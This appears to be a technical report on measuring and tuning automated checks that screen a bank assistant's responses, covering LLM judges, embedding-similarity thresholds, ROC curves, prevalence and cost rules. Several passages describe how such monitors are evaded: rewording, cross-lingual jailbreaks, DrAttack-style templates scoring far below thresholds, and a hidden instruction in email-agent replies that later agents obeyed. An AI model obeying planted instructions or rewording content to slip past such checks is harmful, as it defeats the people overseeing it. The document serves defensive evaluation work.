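*ResearchRubrics* (2025) compares yes/no answers with a three-level scale that adds partial credit. Its judges checked AI-written research reports against specific criteria. Their agreement with people, measured by the F1 score averaged over the possible answers, was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes/no answers and 0.53 to 0.57 for three levels. The yes/no scores may be higher partly because fewer options make it easier to agree by luck. If all answers were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three, a difference almost as large as the one between the judges' results.

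Chance agreement is even more of a problem when violations are rare. If 2% of responses break the rule and two judges each flag a random 2%, they will agree on about 96% of responses without reading any. The bank should look at the judge's detection and false alarm rates rather than how often it agrees with staff.

LLM judges' answers still vary between calls when the question is yes/no. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured how well each judge agreed with itself over three runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama scored 0.33, DeepSeek 0.63 and Qwen 0.79. Researchers commonly want at least 0.8.

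The bank also has no threshold to adjust when the judge returns a single yes or no. It could ask the same question ten times and use the percentage of yes answers as a score from 0 to 100, but that score would measure how consistently the judge returns yes, not how serious the violation is.

The wording of the policy then becomes the main source of error, and asking more judges may not reveal it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 LLMs used the official grading rules to grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The examiners and LLMs largely agreed on ten answers. The other five included answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive law, and the rules don't cover that omission. Two examiners gave these contested answers 6 to 8 points out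 of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. 22 of the LLMs graded in or near the lenient pair's range, and none consistently matched the strict examiner.

The contested answers are few and all concern one question, but a bank could easily face the same problem. For example, the assistant might write, "Many customers your age keep some of their savings in shares." If the policy doesn't specify whether this counts as advice, a panel of judges may agree that it doesn't while the bank's compliance officer thinks it does. The bank should settle such cases itself and add its decisions to the judge's instructions.

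## How well similarity separates disallowed texts from ordinary ones

A similarity score needs a threshold to become a yes/no decision, and the threshold's accuracy depends on how well the scores separate disallowed texts from ordinary ones. If all investment advice scored above 70 and all ordinary responses scored below 60, a threshold of 65 would make no errors. Real scores overlap, so a bank screening for investment advice has to accept some missed advice, some false alarms, or both.

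A toy example shows how much the gap between the average scores of ordinary and disallowed responses matters. Suppose the scores of ordinary responses are normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and those of disallowed responses have the same spread around a higher mean. A false alarm rate of 5% then requires a threshold of about 56. The last column of this table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random disallowed response scores higher than a random ordinary one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for perfect separation.

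| Mean score of disallowed responses | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | 0.76 |
| 60 | 64% | 0.92 |
| 70 | 91% | 0.98 |
| 80 | 99% | 0.998 |

An AUROC of 0.92 sounds impressive, but at this threshold the check misses more than a third of violations.

The scores of disallowed and ordinary texts overlap. An ordinary text can score high because it covers the same subject as a reference text, as the bank's refusal does. Disallowed text can also score low when its wording is unrelated to the references, which may happen with advice to move a pension if the bank's references mention only shares. Raising the threshold so that the refusal passes also lets more of the pension advice through.

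### Refusals, warnings and permitted quotations

An assistant that follows its policy refuses often. Suppose 80 of the 980 ordinary responses in the bank's sample are refusals and the check flags half of them. That gives 40 false alarms and at most 20 correct flags, so precision is at most 33% even if the check makes no other mistakes. Suppose the bank then improves the assistant so that it refuses 98 times and gives advice only twice. If the check still flags half the refusals, precision falls to about 4% at most.

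*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) gives an extreme example using a score that counts harmful keywords. A refusal scores 30 because it contains "harm", "illegal" and "address", while a dangerous answer with none of the listed keywords scores 0. An attack that turned refusals into dangerous answers could therefore lower the average harm score.

Embeddings don't depend on particular keywords, but they can reflect the subject of a response more than what it says about that subject. In Yang and colleagues' test, a score based on the language model BERT ranked all the harmful responses above answers to unrelated requests almost every time, but above a warning on the same subject only 41% of the time. Plain cosine similarity was better at separating harmful responses from warnings.

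Permitted quotations cause the same trouble. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a classifier that combines three word-overlap scores on replies written by an LLM email agent. It flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies:

| Task | Legitimate replies flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary acknowledgment | 0 of 48 |
| Paraphrase of a stored text | 2 of 48 |
| Quotation of a stored text | 37 of 48 |
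| Reuse of a stored template | 31 of 48 |

The user had explicitly asked for the quotations and templates. The overlap was real, but the classifier had no information on whether the user had permitted it. A bank's assistant could have the same problem if it repeats a customer's question before declining to answer, or quotes a fraudster's pitch in a warning.

These 192 replies are an artificial mix, split evenly among four tasks. At a bank whose assistant rarely quotes anything, the overall false alarm rate would be much lower than 36%.

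### API7's test of five encoders

API7 measured both kinds of overlap, but on user requests rather than responses. According to *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, the company used five encoders from four vendors on 1 September 2026 to score 250 texts, half in English and half in Chinese. The texts covered five policies: weapons, illegal drugs, jailbreaks (attempts to make an LLM ignore its rules), disclosure of personal data, and mentions of competitors. Each policy had four stored examples in each language.

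Each language had 75 requests that the policies should catch, 25 ordinary requests on related subjects, and 15 ordinary requests on unrelated subjects. The remaining ten texts were copies of stored examples, which API7 used to confirm that an exact match scores about 1. These are the cosines for English requests and English examples:

| Encoder | Highest unrelated request | Highest related but ordinary request | Median forbidden request | Forbidden requests scoring no higher than the top ordinary one |
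|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.487 | 44% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.228 | 0.498 | 0.448 | 56% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.459 | 0.657 | 0.664 | 49% |
| bge-m3 | 0.480 | 0.629 | 0.600 | 57% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.542 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 12% |

Unrelated requests were easy to separate from forbidden ones. With every encoder, the highest-scoring unrelated request was at least 0.12 below the median forbidden request. Related requests overlapped with forbidden ones in score, so with four of the five encoders, a threshold high enough to pass every ordinary request would have missed about half of the forbidden ones.

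gemini-embedding-001 gave unrelated requests the highest scores but separated forbidden requests from ordinary ones best.

The last column depends on a single ordinary request for each encoder, so one odd request could change it a lot. The detection rates in the next table are less fragile, because API7 set each threshold to allow up to two false alarms among the 40 ordinary requests. The final column combines the five types:

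| Encoder | Threshold | Close paraphrase | Same intent, reworded | Role-play | Indirect approach | Same goal, unrelated words | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.47 | 100% | 53% | 27% | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.43 | 100% | 67% | 40% | 67% | 40% | 63% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.67 | 100% | 93% | 87% | 93% | 73% | 89% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.63 | 100% | 73% | 40% | 60% | 20% | 59% |
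| bge-m3 | 0.61 | 100% | 67% | 40% | 27% | 13% | 49% |

The overall rates depend on API7's choice of 15 requests per type. A bank would catch more of its violations if they were mostly close paraphrases, and fewer if they used new wording. People who know about the check can also reword content to lower its score.

The false alarm rate also depends on what share of ordinary requests are on related subjects. All the unrelated requests scored below the thresholds, so any false alarms came from the 25 related ones, at a rate of up to 8%. If only a tenth of a company's ordinary traffic were on related subjects, the same threshold would produce an overall false alarm rate of at most about 0.8%. If nearly all of it were, the rate could be close to 8%.

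This is a small test that API7 ran on its own method. Each detection rate in the table for a single type of request is based on 15 requests, so one request changes it by about seven points. But API7 had little reason to make the method look weak, since it sells the product.

The larger problem for the bank is that responses differ from requests. A full answer may contain more forbidden detail than the question that prompted it, which could make it easier to catch, but it may also bury that detail in other text. API7's ordinary requests were only related to the forbidden subjects, but an ordinary response, such as a refusal, can repeat the forbidden sentence almost word for word.

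### Examples in one language, traffic in another

API7 also compared Chinese requests with English examples. This table shows how far the median cosine of the forbidden requests moved from its value when both were in English:

| Encoder | Chinese requests, English examples | Chinese requests, Chinese examples |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | −0.086 | +0.016 |
| text-embedding-3-large | −0.109 | −0.024 |
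| qwen3-embedding-8b | −0.107 | −0.004 |
| bge-m3 | +0.009 | +0.048 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | −0.026 | +0.015 |

With the first three encoders, the median similarity score for forbidden requests fell by 0.086 to 0.109 when the requests were in Chinese and the examples were in English. For text-embedding-3-large and qwen3-embedding-8b, the median fell from above the English threshold to below it, so a check that caught most forbidden requests in English would have missed at least half of them in Chinese. Using Chinese examples reversed most or all of the drop.

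The encoder may separate Chinese requests as well as English ones despite the lower median, because ordinary Chinese requests may also score lower against English examples. If so, a lower threshold for Chinese would recover some of the missed requests. API7 doesn't report scores for ordinary Chinese requests. Writing examples in Chinese is simpler than maintaining a second threshold, and it doesn't require knowing those scores.

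Attackers can use this gap. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026), which compares requests in four languages with a fixed English list, cites earlier work in which translating malicious requests made them much more likely to succeed.

### When low similarity is the alarm

A chatbot that looks up documents before answering should stay close to them, so some checks flag responses for too little similarity to those documents rather than too much similarity to disallowed texts. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a chatbot that rejects a response if its average cosine similarity to the retrieved passages is below 0.5. The threshold is meant to catch invented answers and answers unrelated to railways.

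Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested how well a similarity-based score catches hallucinations, which here means responses that the source documents don't support. The score combined embedding distance with two other measures, one of which estimated whether the documents implied each sentence of the response. Sinha set the thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that aims for a chosen detection rate, in this case 95%.

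| Dataset | Where the false responses came from | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Several LLMs | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The swapped answers averaged 0.493 and the correct ones 0.110, on a scale where a higher score means less support from the source. Any threshold in the gap between them works. On HaluEval, the false responses averaged 0.332 and the correct ones 0.302, while scores within each group typically varied by 0.12 to 0.14. The false responses, written by ChatGPT, stayed on the subject and got a detail or an inference wrong, which barely affected the score.

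On HaluEval, the similarity check did no better than chance. Flagging a random 94.5% of responses would give a false alarm rate of 94.5%. At a lower detection rate of 80.6%, the check still flagged 90.2% of the correct responses. At the original detection target, embedding distance alone also flagged every correct response, both with BGE-base and with the larger text-embedding-3-large.

Sinha then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small LLM from 2024, whether each response was faithful to its document. It wrongly flagged only 7% of correct responses, but it caught only 67% of the false ones. Comparing that 7% with the embeddings' 100% is misleading because the detection rates differ. Sinha estimates that at a 67% detection rate, embeddings would wrongly flag about 78% of correct responses, still far more than GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini would also be inadequate for a bank that needs to catch more than two-thirds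 of violations.

The study is a preprint by one researcher, and parts of it are weak. The judge's result comes from about 200 examples, and the appendix gives its false alarm rate as 11% instead of 7%. WikiBio contains only about 19 accurate texts, so the 50% figure for that dataset is very uncertain. Sinha also says the scores on WikiBio and HaluEval point in opposite directions, but the reported averages are higher for false responses on both. Tests of a few methods cannot establish the claim that semantic similarity has a fundamental limit.

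The 100% figure doesn't apply to the bank's check, which flags responses when similarity is high. False responses passed Sinha's test because they resembled the source, whereas the bank's check flags a harmless refusal because it resembles the reference text. A check against a list of approved responses, however, would pass responses with high similarity, as Sinha's test did, so it would let through one that copied an approved answer but changed an interest rate.

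The contrast between the swapped answers and ChatGPT's errors is more useful to the bank than any single rate. To find out whether the check works, staff need to include refusals, fraud warnings and general explanations of shares in their tests. If they test it only on investment advice and answers about opening hours, they will probably see a wide gap in scores and conclude that it works.

### Can a better encoder separate them?

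Better encoders may improve on these results. In API7's test, gemini-embedding-001 caught 89% of forbidden requests, while text-embedding-3-small caught 47% at the same limit on false alarms. Adjusting the threshold would not have closed that gap. But refusals and other reversals of meaning are a harder test than ordinary requests on a related subject.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined reversals with nine encoder set-ups. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by changing most of the words. In Frias's texts, a reversal typically shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, and a full restatement about 6%. A score that partly measures shared wording will therefore favour the reversal.

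To separate wording from meaning, Frias wrote four variants of each instruction. Two kept its meaning and two reversed it, and each pair had one variant in similar words and one in different words. The results depended heavily on which variants Frias compared:

| Comparison | AUROC for ranking the same meaning above the opposite |
|---|---|
| Reversals in similar words against restatements in different words | 0.00 to 0.04 |
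| Reversals and restatements with matched wording, all set-ups | 0.44 to 0.82 |
| Both in similar words, best two encoders | 0.79 to 0.90 |

An AUROC of 0 means that every reversal outscored every restatement. The second and third rows show that some encoders respond to meaning when wording is held equal, so the common claim that embeddings can't represent negation is too strong. But the bank can't hold wording equal, because advice may be given in completely new words and a refusal may repeat the reference text, which is the comparison in the first row.

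Many real refusals are easier to distinguish from disallowed text than the one in our example. "I'm not able to give investment advice" shares little wording with the reference text and would probably score lower. The bank could also instruct its assistant to refuse in a standard sentence, then check how that sentence scores.

Frias also tested a deployed check meant to raise an alarm when an LLM's rewrite changes the meaning of an instruction. It caught none of 56 harmful changes. Replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" left a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the alarm goes off only below 0.60. Switching to the encoder that had done best in the matched test didn't help. On texts from a separate writing session, balanced accuracy was 0.433, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

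As a second repair, Frias fitted a formula that used the share of common words as well as the cosine. Its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on one set of texts but only 0.533 on the separately written texts. A team that had tested the repair only on its own examples might well have adopted it. The sets are small, with only ten text pairs for each combination in the matched test, and LLMs wrote the texts within a single project, so the results are good evidence that the failure can happen but weak evidence of how often it does.

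Cao proposes reweighting the numbers in an embedding instead of replacing the encoder. For each of a set of example sentences, the method calculates how much each number adds to the cosine with a paraphrase and subtracts what it adds to the cosine with a negation. Numbers with a higher average difference get more weight. Cao reports significant gains on negation tests, and the original embeddings remain available for tasks where only the topic matters. The bank would need to try this on real refusals, preferably ones that its own staff didn't write.

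*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of screening requests and responses for Uber's customer-facing assistants. Comparing embeddings with stored examples was the fastest, but the researchers rated it low for classification and for working across different assistants. They also found that the examples took a lot of work to maintain as the assistants changed. Uber instead chose an LLM classifier that reads a written description of what each assistant may do. The classifier's median response time was 95 milliseconds. The paper rates the four methods but doesn't give their error rates, so the comparison doesn't show how many violations the embeddings missed.

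## Choosing the threshold from labelled examples

A bank that screens responses by similarity has to choose the score at which to flag one. It can use the product's default threshold, or it can have staff label a sample of past responses, score them, and count the errors that each possible threshold would produce. Labelling takes more work, but default thresholds have performed poorly in the available tests.

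### Default thresholds

WSO2 documents a default cosine similarity threshold of 0.65 for its prompt guard. API7 used to apply 0.75 when an operator didn't set a threshold. According to *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, older policies that relied on this default keep it, but anyone writing a new policy must now choose a threshold.

API7's measurements suggest it was right to drop the default. In its test of user requests, the median forbidden English request scored below 0.75 with each of the five encoders, so the old default would have missed at least half of these requests. A default can also be too low for some encoders. A threshold of 0.55 would have refused no ordinary requests with text-embedding-3-large, but 55% of them with gemini-embedding-001.

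WSO2 uses the same default threshold, 0.65, for denied and allowed phrases. This is odd because a high threshold reduces false alarms on a denied list but causes them on an allowed list, where the check refuses anything that doesn't match closely enough. API7 tried an allowed list for customer support with text-embedding-3-small, the encoder in WSO2's sample configuration. Genuine support questions scored between 0.309 and 0.574, and off-topic ones scored at most 0.180, so a threshold of 0.65 would have refused all the support questions. Other phrases may produce higher scores, and WSO2 tells operators to treat 0.65 as a starting point.

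Frias looked at default thresholds in software for related tasks. Among toolkits for building LLM applications, LlamaIndex accepts an answer as correct at a cosine of 0.8, and LangChain drops a document as redundant at 0.95. Frias tested five thresholds from existing software and vendor advice, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, with nine encoder set-ups on two tasks. Balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700, and the median was 0.525, barely above chance. The test texts were deliberately hard, with reversals and restatements in matched wording. Results on ordinary traffic would probably be better, but the defaults come with no assurance that they work.

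### The ROC curve

Suppose staff at the bank label 200 disallowed and 1,000 ordinary responses and score all of them. These counts are invented:

| Threshold | Disallowed responses flagged | Ordinary responses flagged | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 190 | 120 | 95% | 12% |
| 60 | 170 | 40 | 85% | 4% |
| 70 | 130 | 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 80 | 70 | 1 | 35% | 0.1% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is too high for any response to reach and both rates are 0%. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up and to the right until the check flags every response and both rates are 100%. A useless score gives a straight diagonal line, and a good one gives a curve that rises steeply before it bends to the right.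 The AUROC is the area under this curve.

The bank should calculate the two rates by applying each threshold to the labelled responses, as in the table, rather than by reading them off a line drawn between points on a ROC curve. Xiao checked the published error rates for 21 versions of the word-overlap classifier that had flagged so many permitted quotations, and all 21 pairs of rates had been interpolated in this way. Applying the thresholds directly changed the false alarm rate in 19 versions and at least one of the two rates in every version.

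The curve shows which combinations of errors are possible, but the bank still needs a rule for choosing among them.

### Youden's index and the F-score

Youden's index is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, and the rule is to pick the threshold where the index is highest. Under this rule, a one-point rise in the detection rate offsets a one-point rise in the false alarm rate.

The F1 score, which combined precision and recall for ROUGE, can do the same for the whole check. A more general version lets the bank say whether precision (P) or recall (R) matters more:

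F-beta = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1 this is F1. A β below 1 favours precision, and a β above 1 favours recall. *AlignTree* (2025), which presents a classifier for catching jailbreaks, uses this formula to set thresholds for nine models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the formula gave 0.59, and the best threshold the researchers found by trying different values was 0.60.

On the bank's sample, the rules disagree:

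| Threshold | Youden's index | Precision in the sample | F1 | F0.5 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **0.83** | 61% | 0.75 | 0.66 | **0.86** |
| 60 | 0.81 | 81% | **0.83** | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 70 | 0.64 | 93% | 0.76 | **0.86** | 0.69 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 99% | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Youden's index is highest at a threshold of 50, F1 at 60 and F0.5 at 70. Youden's index is only slightly lower at 60 than at 50, but a threshold of 50 flags three times as many ordinary responses.

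Researchers often use F1 to choose the similarity threshold above which two texts count as a match. In *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026) had LLMs extract hypotheses from social science papers and compared them with the hypotheses that experts had marked. They rated a sample of extractions by hand, tried cosine thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.01, and kept 0.89, which had the highest F1.

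That highest F1 was only 0.72. If half of the rated extractions were correct, accepting all of them would give an F1 of 0.67, so the best threshold may not have separated correct extractions from incorrect ones very well. One extraction that misstated the hypothesis's central idea scored 0.875, just below the threshold.

Davidov, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages*, needed to know whether a question written by a model meant the same as a reference question. They had people judge a sample of Hebrew pairs, then used F0.5 to choose the threshold because they cared more about precision than recall. This gave a cosine of 0.78, with 96% precision and 70% recall. The threshold also rejected acceptable cases, which made up half of the 50 failed cases they read.

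In a further check, Davidov and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90. The models' scores changed, but the gap between their fine-tuned models and GPT-4o hardly did. A rough threshold is therefore good enough for comparing models in this way. It's less suitable for a bank, where each error blocks a good answer or lets bad advice through.

### Limits on false alarms and misses

A bank may prefer to limit one kind of error in advance. If it capped the false alarm rate at 1%, it would pick 70, the lowest of the four thresholds that stays within the cap. API7 chose its thresholds this way, with a cap of 5%. A cap makes the workload predictable, and the bank can choose the threshold using only ordinary responses, which are easy to collect. It would still need labelled violations to measure how many the check catches.

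Xiao applied a stricter cap to the word-overlap classifier. The rule was to take 192 legitimate replies from an LLM email agent and put the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, so that the check could flag at most three of them. A separate set of 192 legitimate replies, made from different request templates, then served as a test. So did 19 replies that carried a hidden instruction which two later agents obeyed:

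| Threshold | Harmful replies caught | Legitimate replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 of 19 | 70 of 192 |
| Capped | 1 of 19 | 15 of 192 |

Capping the false alarm rate removed most of the false alarms but also nearly all of the detections. On the new replies, the false alarm rate was about 8% instead of under 2%. On replies from a second LLM, it was 36% after the same procedure. So a cap that holds on the labelled sample may fail on responses of a different kind.

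The bank could instead require a minimum precision. If it wants at least 90% of flagged responses to be real violations, it would again choose a threshold of 70, where precision in the sample is 93%. That figure is a poor guide to precision in everyday use, as the next part shows.

The most cautious rule is to set the threshold at the lowest score of any known violation, so that the check misses none of them. In the invented sample, ten violations score below 50, so the threshold would be below 50 and the false alarm rate would be at least 12%. A single strange or mislabelled example could push the threshold much lower.

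Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, compared this zero-miss threshold with Youden's. They used three classifiers they had trained themselves, not similarity scores, and tested them on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts. The false alarm rates here follow from the precision and recall they report:

| Classifier | Youden's threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Zero-miss threshold | False alarm rate |
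|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 6% | 0.13 | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 25% | 0.15 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 100% | 3% | 0.80 | 3% |

For BERT, catching the last 14 toxic texts meant flagging 53 more harmless ones. For Llama, the two rules gave the same threshold because the classifier separated toxic from harmless texts almost perfectly. The zero-miss rule therefore flags more harmless texts as the two groups' scores overlap more.

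The zero-miss rule can also miss toxic texts that weren't used to set the threshold. Each classifier's threshold was set so that it missed none of 100 toxic texts. But when Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on a larger collection of known toxic texts, each one gave some of them scores of 0.07 or less, well below its threshold.

### Precision when violations are rare

One in six responses in the bank's labelled sample is disallowed. Staff would have collected extra violations on purpose, because a random sample might contain hardly any. Suppose that in everyday use the assistant writes a million responses, of which 1,000 are disallowed, a prevalence of 0.1%. With the same detection and false alarm rates, the check would give these results:

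| Threshold | Disallowed responses flagged | Ordinary responses flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 119,880 | 0.8% | 0.02 |
| 60 | 850 | 39,960 | 2.1% | 0.04 |
| 70 | 650 | 9,990 | 6.1% | 0.11 |
| 80 | 350 | 999 | 25.9% | 0.30 |

The precision at a threshold of 70 has fallen from 93% to 6.1%, although the check makes the same decision about every response as before. For a prevalence π, detection rate D and false alarm rate F, the formula is

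precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

When π is small, false alarms from ordinary responses far outnumber correct flags. Even the Llama classifier that Kezins and colleagues tested, which had 97% precision on their balanced sample, would have about 3% precision at this prevalence.

The threshold with the highest F1 is now 80 instead of 60, because F1 depends on precision and precision depends on prevalence. A bank that chooses its threshold by F1 on a sample full of violations gets one suited to that sample rather than to its real traffic. It should calculate precision and F1 from the two rates and its best estimate of the real prevalence. Youden's index and the 1% cap give the same thresholds as before, since they don't use prevalence.

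None of the four thresholds reaches the minimum precision of 90%. To reach it with a detection rate of 35%, the check could flag only about four ordinary responses in 100,000. Most similarity scores could not realistically meet that limit, given how much the scores for refusals and violations can overlap.

A check with low precision can still be useful, depending on what happens to the responses it flags. At a precision of 6.1%, staff read about 16 flagged responses to find one violation, which may be fine if the check only logs them. It's much worse if the check blocks them, because customers lose about 15 harmless answers for every violation it stops.

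### What a miss costs compared with a false alarm

To weigh the two errors directly, the bank can put a cost on each. The cost of a false alarm might be the minutes an employee spends reading the response, or a customer's annoyance at getting no answer. A missed piece of investment advice might lead to a complaint or a fine. Only the ratio matters for the threshold, so this table counts everything in false alarms, for the same million responses:

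| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 119,880 | 124,880 | **169,880** |
| 60 | 150 | 39,960 | 54,960 | 189,960 |
| 70 | 350 | 9,990 | **44,990** | 359,990 |
| 80 | 650 | 999 | 65,999 | 650,999 |

The best threshold is 70 if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and 50 if a miss is as bad as 1,000.

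The bank can choose a threshold with only a rough idea of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Of the four thresholds, 80 is best if a miss is up to 30 times as bad as a false alarm, 70 if it is between 30 and 150 times as bad, 60 between 150 and 800, and 50 above that. If a miss is less than three times as bad, the bank would do better to switch the check off. Most compliance officers could probably say which range applies, even if they disagreed about the exact figure. If some violations are much worse than others, the bank can give them separate reference texts and thresholds.

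The calculation also reveals what Youden's index assumes. The average cost per response is

π(1 − D) × C_miss + (1 − π)F × C_false

where C_miss and C_false are the costs of one miss and one false alarm. If π × C_miss equals (1 − π) × C_false, minimising this cost is the same as maximising D − F, which is Youden's index. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that happens when a miss costs 999 false alarms. A bank that uses Youden's index has in effect accepted this ratio, probably without knowing it. This is also why Youden's index and a cost of 1,000 both point to a threshold of 50.

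### Turning a score into a probability of violation

With labelled responses, the bank can also estimate how likely a response with a given score is to break the rule. Logistic regression fits the same S-shaped curve that Tacheny fitted to human similarity ratings, but here the labels are yes or no. For a score s, the estimated probability of violation is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

The program chooses the a and b that make the staff's labels most likely. For the invented sample, a = 0.16 and b = −10.2 fit the counts well. At a score of 75, the curve gives an 86% probability that a response is disallowed, and of the 69 labelled responses that score from 70 up to 80, 60 (87%) are disallowed.

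These probabilities are right for the labelled sample but far too high for everyday use, where violations are rarer. The correction is easiest with odds, which are p/(1 − p). In the sample, the odds that a response is disallowed are 200 to 1,000, or 1 to 5. In everyday use they are 1 to 999. The bank divides the estimated odds by 1/5 and multiplies them by 1/999, which comes to dividing them by about 200. At a score of 75, the odds fall from about 6 to about 0.03, and the probability from 86% to 2.9%:

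| Score | Probability in the labelled sample | Probability in everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 65 | 55% | 0.6% |
| 75 | 86% | 2.9% |
| 85 | 97% | 13% |

The correction works only if the proportion of violations is the sole difference between the sample and everyday traffic. If staff wrote the 200 violations by rewording the reference texts, those violations would score higher than real ones, and changing the odds wouldn't fix that.

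A cost rule then gives the threshold. If the bank flags a response, its average cost is (1 − p) × C_false, because the flag is a mistake only when the response is ordinary. If the bank lets the response through, its average cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is at least as cheap when

p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the bank should flag every response with a probability of at least 1/101, or about 1%. This corresponds to a score of 68 on the corrected curve. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the minimum probability falls to about 0.1% and the score to 54. Both scores agree well with the cost table, which considered only four thresholds.

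Raising the limit from 1% to 50%, so that the bank flags only responses that are more likely than not to be violations, would be right only if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad. Here it would put the threshold at 97. Skipping the prevalence correction would make the threshold too low. On the uncorrected curve, a probability of 1% corresponds to a score of 35, and the check would flag far more than 12% of ordinary responses.

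For a single set of costs, the probability curve gives one score threshold, which the bank could have found from the cost table. The curve is more useful when conditions change. If violations became ten times as common, the bank could adjust the odds and lower the threshold from 68 to 54 without any further labelling.

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that estimates probabilities in a similar way but screens users' prompts instead of responses. A classifier uses the 384 numbers in a prompt's embedding to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. They tried seven classifiers, including logistic regression, which gives each number its own weight instead of using one similarity score.

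The classifiers' training data contained 13,000 harmful and 13,000 ordinary prompts, so their probabilities apply to traffic in which half of all prompts are harmful. The default threshold is 0.25. If the probabilities are accurate for that mix but only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful in practice, a prompt at the threshold has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being harmful. Flagging it then makes sense only if a miss is at least as bad as about 3,000 false alarms. That trade-off might be reasonable for dangerous requests, but an operator is unlikely to infer it from a threshold of 0.25.

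### Two thresholds with a middle band

The bank can use two thresholds, passing responses that score below the lower one, blocking those at or above the upper one, and sending the rest to a person or an LLM judge. Ahmed and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for Reflex-Guard but didn't test it. Reflex-Guard would handle clear cases itself and send prompts near the threshold to a person or an LLM judge.

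The invented example shows why it could help. Suppose the bank uses thresholds of 60 and 80, and an LLM judge catches 90% of the violations it reads and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary responses. For the million responses:

| Arrangement | Violations caught | Ordinary responses blocked | Responses the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 60 alone | 850 | 39,960 | 0 |
| Threshold of 80 alone | 350 | 999 | 0 |
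| Judge alone | 900 | 49,950 | 1,000,000 |
| Thresholds of 60 and 80, judge in between | 800 | 2,947 | 39,461 |
| Judge for every score of 60 or more | 765 | 1,998 | 40,810 |

With the middle band, the check catches nearly as many violations as a threshold of 60 alone and blocks less than a tenth as many ordinary responses. It also blocks far fewer ordinary responses than the judge would alone, because the 96% of them that score below 60 never reach the judge. But the 150 violations that score below 60 get through, however good the judge is.

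These figures assume that the judge is as accurate in the middle band as elsewhere. It may well be less accurate there, because the band would contain the refusals, warnings and quotations that are hard to tell from advice. The bank should measure the judge's error rates on responses from that band.

The last two rows differ in whether the check blocks responses that score 80 or more without sending them to the judge. Automatic blocking catches 35 more violations but also blocks 949 more ordinary responses, so it is worthwhile only if missing a violation is more than about 27 times as bad as blocking an ordinary response. It avoids few calls to the judge, since only 1,349 responses in a million score that high.

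The cost rule also covers human review of the band, if the reviewer makes no mistakes. A review is worthwhile when it costs less than both p × C_miss, the average cost of passing the response, and (1 − p) × C_false, the average cost of blocking it. Suppose a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, and a review costs a fifth as much as a false alarm. Review is then worthwhile for every response with a probability of violation between 0.2% and 80%. On the corrected curve, the band starts at a score of 58 and has no upper end, because even a score of 100 gives a probability of only 62%. When violations are this rare, cheap review may therefore make automatic blocking unnecessary. But the band would hold roughly 50,000 responses in a million, or about 420 hours of reading at 30 seconds each, and customers in a live chat won't wait for a person to review a response, so an LLM judge is more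 realistic there.

The band's position also matters, because a band around the existing threshold, which Ahmed and colleagues recommend, can miss attacks that score far below it. They tested Reflex-Guard on 60 prompts in the style of DrAttack, an attack that hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking template. The tool caught none of them at its default threshold of 0.25. The prompts' average score was 0.05, so a band from, say, 0.15 to 0.35 would have missed nearly all of them too.

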